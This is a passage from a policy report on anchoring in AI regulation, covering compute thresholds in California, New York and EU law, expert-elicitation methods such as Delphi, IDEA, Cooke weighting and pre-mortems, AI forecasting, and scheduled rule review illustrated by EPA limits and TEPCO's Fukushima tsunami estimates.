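No Californian official has a similar power. A supporter quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis said that SB 53 would let the attorney general adjust its scope, but the final law has no such provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

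### When a persisting number is anchoring

When a number persists in AI rules, that is a sign of anchoring only if the number moves drafters' estimates of the best threshold closer to it than the information it provides justifies. It could also persist for at least four other reasons.

The number may be informative. If so, drafters who had never seen it would reach a similar one from the evidence, and would change it when the evidence changed. California's law partly fits this explanation, because its 10²⁶ threshold covered about two known models in 2025, which is appropriate for a law aimed at the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended the same number to the EU that year, but one of them, Lennart Heim, had already written about the American threshold, so their recommendation is not an independent check.

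The explanation fits New York less well. A threshold of 10²⁶ was ahead of every known model in October 2023. With growth of 4.5 times a year, a drafter who wanted to be equally far ahead in March 2026 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. New York's legislators may have had a different aim, but they used the same number. In the EU, where the aim implies a rising threshold, information cannot explain why 10²⁵ has stayed. A preference for round numbers cannot explain much of the delay either. Someone who uses only powers of ten should move up once the best figure is about 3.2 times the old one, which takes about nine months at that growth rate.

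Another possibility is that the number is a convenient point of agreement. Drafters may privately prefer different thresholds but choose the one everyone already knows, in which case they would all switch if a major jurisdiction adopted another. The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the United States. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and to match a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. A shared threshold spares companies from working out which of several definitions applies. However, drafters anchored on the number could have produced the same laws, so the similarity does not establish what they privately preferred.

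If numbers stay fixed because laws are hard to change, they should persist where a change needs new legislation and move where officials can act alone. The Commission's guidelines fit this pattern. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft used 10²² operations and the final version 10²³. The officials raised their own first number tenfold within months, though they might have raised it further if they had started from a different one. But the 10²⁵ threshold has not moved, although it is one of the few parts of the AI Act that the Commission can amend without new legislation. The difficulty of changing laws also cannot explain why California chose 10²⁶ in September 2025. Trump had revoked the executive order eight months earlier, and the legislators were writing a new law, so they could have chosen another number without extra legal work.

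Finally, interested parties may defend the number. If so, we would expect those who benefit from it to lobby to keep it, and the number to change when they lose influence. In Europe, the best-documented pressure has been to change it. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI puts two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵, so both would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶. The number stayed the same despite this pressure, which suggests that either others defended it or something else kept it in place. In the United States, a high threshold benefits developers who stay below it, but that does not show that they lobbied for it.

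None of the four explanations accounts well for the EU's number. Anchoring may be the reason, but so may delay, since the Commission has had many other AI rules to write. Anchoring alone would not explain the inaction. Experts and governments have told the Commission that 10²⁵ is out of date, and officials could agree and still not get round to changing it.

### The defence of a crude number

Many supporters of compute thresholds would say that the exact number matters little. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for choosing which models to scrutinize further, partly because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. A company can tell before training whether its model will exceed a fixed threshold, and regulators can then examine the model itself.

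This is a good defence of the EU's rule, because officials can correct mistakes on both sides of the threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. But both corrections take staff time, so they become harder to make if the threshold captures too many models.

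A threshold that is too high does more damage in California than in Europe, because no California official can apply SB 53 to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous the model is. The legislators recognised that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and said that more legislation might then be necessary.

A fixed number also provides less certainty than it seems to. Outsiders have to estimate a model's training computation, and Erben and colleagues note that estimates from the two main methods can differ by a factor of two. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that the model had used 40% of GPT-4's computation, which would be about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 10²⁵ because it outperformed an earlier model that had used that much. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects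 more broadly that the Act's category of systemic risk builds in uncertainty instead of resolving it.

Even where the defence succeeds, it justifies having a stable number, but not any particular number. A threshold of 10²⁷ would have been just as clear. Companies also need a predictable threshold more than a fixed one. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could be kept at one-tenth the size of the largest known training run, which would have given 4.6 × 10²⁵ in mid-2025. However, a rival's larger model could then raise the threshold while a company was planning its own model. A schedule of increases published in advance would avoid this.

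### An experiment with drafters

Researchers could test for anchoring by recruiting legislative lawyers, agency officials and committee staff to draft a threshold for a fictional country. They would all read the same file describing the country's AI models, how much computation each had used and how it had performed on tests of dangerous capabilities. The file would also state the law's aim, for example to cover every model with at least an even chance of failing those tests. It would measure computation in an invented unit, so that nobody could write 10²⁶ from memory. The researchers would generate the data themselves, so they would know which threshold best met the aim.

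They would then randomly assign the drafters to five groups:

- Two groups would draw a number from a drum, which the researchers had arranged to give either 100 or 100,000 units.
- Two groups would see one of the same numbers as the threshold in a neighbouring country's law, with a note that the neighbour had chosen it before any of these models existed.
- The last group would see no number.

Participants who saw a number would first say whether the best threshold was higher or lower than that number. Everyone would then privately estimate the threshold that best met the aim, with a prize for accuracy. Afterwards, they would say what number they would put in the bill.

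A difference in private estimates between the two drum groups would show anchoring, because a number from a drum carries no information about AI models, nobody else has adopted it, no law contains it and no company benefits from it. If the neighbour's number changed only what drafters put in the bill, the cause would be its value as a point of agreement. To test whether the difficulty of amending a law matters, researchers could present the number as the country's existing law and vary whether an agency or only the legislature could change it. To test the effect of company interests, they could ask some drafters to advise a company that benefits from the number. Either cause should change the number in the bill but not the private estimates.

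The researchers should calculate the anchoring index from powers of ten, because drafters choose between thresholds that differ by factors of ten. Suppose the median private estimates in the drum groups were 1,000 and 8,000 units. In ordinary units, the index would be 7,000 / 99,900, or 0.07, which looks negligible. In powers of ten, the anchors are 2 and 5 and the estimates are 3 and 3.9, so the index is 0.9 / 3, or 0.3.

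The experiment would be feasible with about 200 people. In the legal studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, the corrected difference between high and low anchors was 0.62 standard deviations. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

A positive result would show that drafters are prone to anchoring under these conditions, but not that anchoring explains the thresholds set in Sacramento or Brussels. Researchers would need to know what the drafters thought before they saw an earlier number to show that. The next committee to set a threshold could provide this evidence by recording each member's own figure, with reasons, before anyone circulates another jurisdiction's law.

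## Structured judgement before a decision

Several procedures are meant to improve a judgement before anyone acts on it. The simplest is to ask each committee member for a figure before anyone circulates one. Researchers have tested most of these procedures, but usually on ecologists, students or intelligence analysts and almost never on people who regulate AI. The best-supported approach is to collect separate written estimates and combine them. Some better-known methods, including the devil's advocate and a matrix that intelligence agencies teach their analysts, have performed worse than their reputations suggest.

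### Writing first and talking afterwards

An agency that wants independent estimates gives every panel member the same file, without a proposed figure. Each member privately writes down a number, a range and the main reasons. The panel then talks, and each member writes a second estimate. Leaving out the figure and collecting private estimates before the discussion protects members from anchoring on management's figure or the first speaker's.

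Members should write numbers, because words can hide disagreement. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recall that in 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chance of success at roughly 30%, but told him that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote their report later said they had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds than that, and the invasion failed.

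Letting forecasters confer can make them more accurate, even if independent errors cancel out. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteer forecasters to work alone or in teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that the teams were significantly more accurate in each of four years. In the foreign policy experiments described earlier, however, groups were just as biased as individuals. This difference may be because the forecasting teams competed on accuracy and had months to share information about events that would soon be settled.

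The tournament's results support discussion, but the tournament did not test whether teams do better when members write first. The reason to add that step comes from the research on groups, in which anchors had changed members' preferences before the discussion properly began. Writing first takes an agency perhaps half an hour.

### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to contradict a famous one. The IDEA protocol is a modified version in which the experts also talk to each other:

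- **Investigate:** each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate with reasons.
- **Discuss:** the experts see each other's estimates and talk about the disagreements, guided by a facilitator.
- **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second estimate.
- **Aggregate:** the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The experts do not have to agree.

To reduce overconfidence, organisers ask each expert for four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might guess that a safety filter misses 14% of harmful requests and be 60% confident that the figure is between 10% and 20%. To compare her answer with her colleagues', the organisers can convert it into an 80% range by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each limit by 80/60,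 which gives a range of about 8.7% to 22%. She can then object if the new range does not match what she believes.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef. Participants worked remotely in eight groups over five weeks to predict 14 measurements, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. Eighteen people withdrew after the first round, and one question never received a usable answer.

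Groups did better than individuals in the second round, with a median error score of 0.027 compared with 0.035. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a difference of one question out of 13. Part of the gain came from clearing up misunderstandings. Two participants' second answers were more than 20 starfish closer to the true density of 0.14 per two-minute survey, probably because they had misread the question the first time.

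Of the 58 people who stayed in the study, 44 revised at least one best guess, but the typical participant revised only three of the 13. Hemming and colleagues think that participants anchored strongly on their own first estimates, as people in the Sydney experiment on task times seem to have done. About two-thirds of individuals' revisions brought their best guesses closer to the truth, but only 52% of revisions to the groups' combined estimates did, which is hardly better than chance. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement could have come simply from thinking again.

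Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and the average of all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. An agency may therefore do as well with a small, varied panel as with a large, eminent one. The researchers also suspected that past data in the questionnaire had acted as an anchor, and recommend holding such data back until the discussion.

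Researchers have begun to use IDEA for AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate the numbers in step-by-step models of how AI could cause harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cybercrime, with experts estimating how each risk factor would change if AI reached a given score on a test. For a single ransomware model, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and written reasons. Two rounds of this take weeks or months. AI overtook one panel's forecasts within three weeks, so an agency that uses the full procedure should limit it to the few numbers its decision depends on.

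### What 272 experts said about AI risk

The largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks. Each covered only the areas they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

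The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. With "pragmatic" measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
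| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Whether a risk crosses the 10% line can depend on how the scale describes each level of harm, such as the million deaths. The researchers call the line a descriptive reference level and warn that "small changes in the rubric anchors", meaning these descriptions, "could shift individual domains across the threshold." The first version of the scale, for example, counted a loss of $10 billion as catastrophic. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. Under the original definition, experts should have given those risks a probability close to 100%.

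Sampling adds uncertainty. The estimate for false or misleading information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different group of similar experts might have put it below the line. People worried about AI may also be more willing to join such a study, and specialists in a risk may be the most worried about it.

The 18 figures also do not imply that some catastrophe is likely, because the combined probability depends on how correlated the risks are. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all happened together or not at all. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

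The paper does not report how much the ratings changed between rounds. This matters because the form was already filled in with experts' earlier answers when they returned. That saved them time, but it also showed them their first ratings again and made keeping those ratings the easiest choice. The data are public, so other researchers can measure the change. To test for self-anchoring, the organisers of the next study could leave the form blank for a random half of the panel.

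### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five experts put the risk of an incident at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 16%. They see that the median is 5%, and in the next round each moves halfway towards it, to 3.5%, 4.5%, 5%, 6.5% and 10.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved from 14 points to 7, and another such round would halve it again. But the median is still 5%, and nobody has learned anything about the risk. If the true figure is 15%, the median is as wrong as before, and the expert who first said 16% is now further from the true figure.

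When experts' answers converge, the agreement is good evidence only if they were persuaded by something besides each other's answers, such as a fact that one expert knew or a mistake that another corrected. Organisers can check this by asking everyone who changes an answer what persuaded them. An expert who lowered an estimate just because the others were lower had a poor reason, unless the others knew more.

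Nobody can measure the accuracy of forecasts about long-term risks in time to inform a decision. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on agreement instead, through a method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide proven forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer. The teams get feedback within days, even on a question about 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe the scores as a "silver standard" and an imperfect proxy for accuracy. Two teams that share a false belief would still score well, because each would predict the other's answer correctly.

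Sometimes an agency is better off looking for disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a "policy Delphi" from mid-2024, in which 29 European AI experts rated how feasible, desirable and important various policies were. The organisers deliberately recruited people from different fields and used the first round to find the issues that divided them most. This method suits questions of value, such as how much risk to accept, because averaging the answers would hide the choice politicians have to make.

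### Weighting experts by a test

If some experts are better calibrated than others, a simple average wastes information. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, weights each expert's estimates by performance on a test. The experts answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that has a 5% chance of being too low.

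On 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Her calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, have a record at least as far from this pattern as hers. She also receives an informativeness score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. Then

weight = calibration × informativeness, divided by the total for all experts

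Suppose three experts take the test and then estimate the share of harmful requests that a new safety filter will miss. The informativeness scores are invented, but the calibration scores follow from the test results.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below / lower part / upper part / above | 1 / 10 / 8 / 1 | 2 / 7 / 8 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 5 / 6 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
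| Informativeness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.0002 |
| Weight | 65% | 35% | 0.03% |
| Estimate for the filter | 12% | 20% | 2% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 11.3%. The weighted average is 0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 20, or about 14.8%. The full method combines the experts' whole ranges in the same proportions. Expert C gave the most precise answers and might well have dominated a meeting, but she has almost no influence on the result because half of the true answers fell outside her ranges.

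The evidence that weighting experts by their answers to test questions improves accuracy is weaker than the idea's appeal suggests. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the method with simple averaging in 45 studies. But they judged the results by the method's own scores and on the same questions that had set the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Both choices favour the method, so a fair comparison would need new questions.

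*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) makes that comparison in a simulation with eight experts, 20 test questions and 40 new ones. Plain weights like those in the table reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Practitioners often also exclude experts who score below a cut-off, which they choose so that the combined answers score best on the test. This "optimised" version gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions. An agency that uses the method should therefore prefer the plain weights, although real experts may differ less than the simulated ones.

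Calibration tests are also often too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Many studies use about ten questions. A short test can identify someone like Expert C, but it cannot reliably rank two competent people.

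Forecasting tournaments provide much longer records. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to forecasters who had been accurate, discounted old forecasts and made the combined probability more extreme where past results justified it. Mellers and colleagues report that these three adjustments together were up to 60% more accurate than a simple average. For AI, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. In the existential risk tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so weighting them by that accuracy would have done little to settle their disagreement about long-term risk.

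### Imagining that the plan has failed

The pre-mortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, targets overconfidence in a plan. The leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service training sheet for US forecasters, the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and sees a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster". Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader then revises the plan. The exercise takes about an hour.

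A premortem resembles considering the opposite, except that people treat the failure as certain. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, reports that participants in a 1989 experiment produced about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. Supporters often miscite the experiment as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

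Later tests are more informative. In one experiment described in the same review, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and the pre-mortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the pre-mortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible. Those teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

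*Improving Planning*, a thesis on the pre-mortem, found that teams of army cadets who used the technique made fewer errors in field exercises without taking longer to plan. In one experiment, people who did a pre-mortem produced more reasons for failure than people who imagined a worst case, but in another they did not. Much of the benefit may come from any serious request to think about failure.

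*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence, but they also blamed their imagined failures more on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. Developers who imagined a disaster after releasing a model might blame criminals or a reckless rival and leave their own testing unchanged. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the team controls, though nobody seems to have tested this.

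Lower confidence after a pre-mortem is an improvement only for people who were too confident, as with training against overconfidence. The most dependable result of a pre-mortem is the list of risks, which a safety team can check one by one.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the favoured option, to stop the group from agreeing too early and looking only for supporting evidence. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested the role in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups that faced someone who sincerely disagreed produced more original thoughts than groups with an assigned critic, even when the assigned critic believed the argument.

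A likely reason is that colleagues know the advocate is playing a part, so they feel no need to work out why a sensible person might disagree with them. The group can also feel satisfied that it has heard the other side. The experiment measured the quality of people's thinking, so it does not show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. It does suggest that an AI company should not rely on asking one director to "play the sceptic" before a release. The first round of private estimates is a better way to find a critic, because it shows who really thinks the risk is high. The chair can ask that person to speak first.

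### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the tendency to settle on one explanation and collect support for it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. An AI regulator might use the method to decide whether a model's odd behaviour came from a software fault, an outside attack or deception by the model.

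The method is sensible in theory, but intelligence agencies taught it for years before anyone tested it properly. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

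Two statistical corrections helped much more. The analysts' probabilities for a set of explanations often did not add up to 100%, although exactly one of the explanations had to be true. The researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61%. The task was artificial, with all the relevant numbers supplied, and analysts with years of practice might use the table better. Still, a regulator with three explanations for an incident can apply both corrections in a spreadsheet, whereas the training takes longer and slightly reduced accuracy.

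### Having to justify a decision

Officials usually have to justify their decisions, and the form this duty takes affects how well they think. They may have to answer for how things turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability). In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn of the duty only after making up their minds tend to defend their decision.

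Groups anchored less when they had to account for how they reached their decision, which fits this conclusion. The rarity of disasters is another reason to judge the process. A reckless approval will usually turn out well, so an agency that rewarded good outcomes would usually reward it.

The advantage of judging people by their method can reverse when outcomes are frequent and easy to check. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand tournament forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, though the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. An AI agency could therefore score its staff on short-term forecasts and review their reasoning on catastrophic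 risks.

Requiring a justification can also do harm. Christensen (2018) found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations became worse at using the information in front of them. Politicians are practised at defending positions, so having to give reasons may lead them to build a case for what they already believe. This matters for AI because ministers and legislators make many of the final decisions. Requiring ministers to give reasons for a decision on a form could strengthen their prior opinions. It might be safer to ask them, before they take a position, what evidence would change their decision, but this too needs testing.

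### An AI forecast as a second opinion

An agency can also consult AI systems, which are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

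The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

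A second opinion is most valuable when its errors are independent of those in the first. If an official and an AI system are equally accurate, the official should move halfway towards the system's figure. This halves her expected squared error if the two err independently, but helps less if both have relied on the same source. AI forecasts may be less independent than they look. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none clearly beat it. Where a prediction market exists, an agency could use its price instead of an AI forecast.

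Asking more systems does not reliably solve the problem. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots. Many of the 274 were presumably weak, and systems built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes.

The same caution applies to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which describes a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. Each model plays an expert with a different background, gives an estimate with reasons, and revises it after feedback from a mediator, also a language model. If one model plays all the parts, agreement among the simulated experts proves little. But organisers can rerun such a panel as often as they like with different wording or evidence. An agency could change one number in the briefing file, see how far the estimates move, and so find a likely anchor before any human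 reads the file.

People may also trust the machine too much. *Automation Bias* (2012), a review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of studies of computer advice, mainly to doctors, found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The civil servants answered soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made them wary. American judges often override risk software, so the danger of over-reliance depends on the setting.

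Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they doubt that awareness is enough. The provider carries the duty, but much of the bias arises from conditions that the organisation using the system controls. It is also hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system when nobody knows the correct answer. An explanation did not help the Italian nurses resist last year's score, which supports the researchers' doubt.

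A stronger safeguard is to treat the AI system's estimate like any other panel member's. The official writes down her own estimate and reasons before seeing the system's, then records what she changed and why. After a few hundred short-term questions, the agency can compare her first estimates, the system's estimates and her final ones with what happened. If her final estimates are less accurate than the system's, she is giving the advice too little weight or following it on the wrong questions. If they are less accurate than her own first estimates, the agency should stop showing her the advice until it finds out why.

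## Scheduled reassessment after a decision

Even a careful decision about AI can go out of date when a new model appears or a safeguard fails. Structured reassessment is a required second look at a rule, with set questions and evidence. Nobody appears to have shown that it makes rules more accurate, though it is an obvious remedy for a technology that changes within months. In older fields, agencies have often missed or postponed their reviews. Three years before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach about the height of the one that later struck, but did little in response.

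### Four designs

The simplest design is a review date, by which officials must re-examine a rule. This can correct overprecision, because officials who were too sure of the rule have to look at evidence they might otherwise have ignored. But if they miss the date, the rule usually stays as it is.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This works against status quo bias because keeping the rule takes more effort than dropping it. But renewal can become a habit. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

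A trigger starts a review when a particular event occurs, such as a serious accident or a model passing a test of dangerous capabilities. It helps people who would otherwise react too slowly to news, because they decide in advance what should change their minds. It fails if nobody notices the event, or if the people who chose the trigger were overconfident about which events to expect.

Lawmakers can also give the review to a body that did not make the rule. Outside reviewers have no earlier estimate of their own to anchor on and no need to defend the rule to protect their reputations. Outside review is the only one of these designs that weakens bad incentives, provided the rule's makers do not choose or pay the reviewers.

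### Why the old rule keeps its pull

Whichever design lawmakers choose, reviewers normally begin by reading the old rule, so its number can act as an anchor even for outsiders. Suppose they give the old figure a weight *w* that it does not deserve:

new figure = *w* × old figure + (1 − *w*) × figure the evidence supports

If *w* is 0.5, the old figure is 20 and the evidence supports 100, the first review produces 60, the second 80 and the third 90. Regular reviews therefore remove most of the error in the end, as long as the right answer stays the same. If the right answer keeps rising by *d* between reviews, the rule never catches up. After several rounds, each review leaves it behind by

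lag = *w* × *d* / (1 − *w*)

When *w* is 0.5, the lag equals the review interval *d*, so a yearly review produces a rule that is a year out of date when it appears. Reviewing every six months would cut the lag to six months if the reviewers anchored no more strongly than before.

An old figure sometimes deserves weight because it may rest on good evidence. But if the reviewers have all that evidence, along with anything learned since, giving the figure extra weight counts the same evidence twice.

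### Air quality and other American reviews

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an unusually strict duty to review its decisions. The Clean Air Act requires it to re-examine its limits on common air pollutants every five years in light of the latest science, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

The agency has often missed these dates. In 1978 it limited lead in the air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and it kept that limit for 30 years while research found harm to children at lower and lower exposures. In 2008, after an environmental group sued and a court set a deadline, it cut the limit to 0.15. A tenfold cut in a single step suggests that the old limit had little influence on officials once they had to decide, which nobody had forced them to do for decades.

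Reviews of other pollutants are harder to interpret. The EPA has kept its main carbon monoxide limits since 1971 through several reviews, either because the limits were sound or because reviewers anchored on them. In December 2020 it kept its yearly limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and in February 2024 it cut the limit to 9. Some new studies had appeared by then, but the change of president probably mattered more.

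Most American rules have weaker review duties. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined reviews at nine agencies. Mandatory reviews usually led to no change, while voluntary ones led to changes more often. This suggests that a legal duty can produce many reviews with little visible result. It does not show that requiring reviews makes them worse, because agencies presumably choose to review rules they already want to change.

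A review is more informative when it compares a prediction with what happened. The economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson did this in 2000 for 28 regulations, and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three. An agency that knew it had a similar record could correct its next estimate.

No study appears to have compared similar rules with and without scheduled review to see which were more accurate. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center recommends designing rules so that people can evaluate them later, and inviting independent reviewers to do so. Its commentary also says that researchers have not yet established whether such changes reduce regulators' errors. The evidence so far consists mainly of individual histories.

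### What TEPCO knew about the tsunami

Nuclear regulators in many countries require a full safety review of each plant about every ten years, and they also require reviews in response to events. After a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in 1999, France re-examined flood protection at all its nuclear plants. Japan had both scheduled and event-driven reviews before 2011, but they did not prevent the Fukushima Daiichi accident.

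The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the plant's first reactor in 1966. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO designed the defences for a water level of 3.122 metres, based on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis. TEPCO applied it, raised the design level to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, moved pumps higher and made buildings more watertight. The reassessment improved the plant's protection, but not nearly enough.

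The new method relied on known sources of past tsunamis, and there was no record of a great tsunami starting in the ocean trench off Fukushima. A government earthquake research body still thought one could start there. In 2008 TEPCO tested the idea by taking a model of the 1896 tsunami, which had struck further north, and moving its source to the sea off Fukushima. Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011) reports TEPCO's finding that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could send a wave of nearly 16 metres towards the plant.

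In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers took the estimate to Sakae Muto, deputy head of its nuclear division. He approved a plan to ask the civil engineers' society to review its guidelines. According to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), the company took no specific protective measures in response, and its board did not discuss the estimate.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why a regulatory panel had ignored a huge tsunami that struck the region in the ninth century. TEPCO looked for traces of that tsunami and reported finding no sediment from it in the south of Fukushima prefecture (TEPCO, 2011). The company explained its estimates to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, at a meeting that one official remembered as polite and lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

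The earthquake came four days later. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* reports that the tsunami was 14 metres high and that the plant was prepared for 5.7 metres. The water disabled the cooling systems, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

A formal reassessment had been under way since 2006, when the regulator told power companies to check existing plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO had put off its final report for the reassessment from June 2009 to January 2016.

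### Bias or incentives?

Anchoring explains little of this. If TEPCO's engineers had anchored on the old estimate of 5.7 metres, we would expect their new one to be only somewhat higher, such as 8 or 9 metres. They calculated nearly 16 metres, and their managers then declined to act on it.

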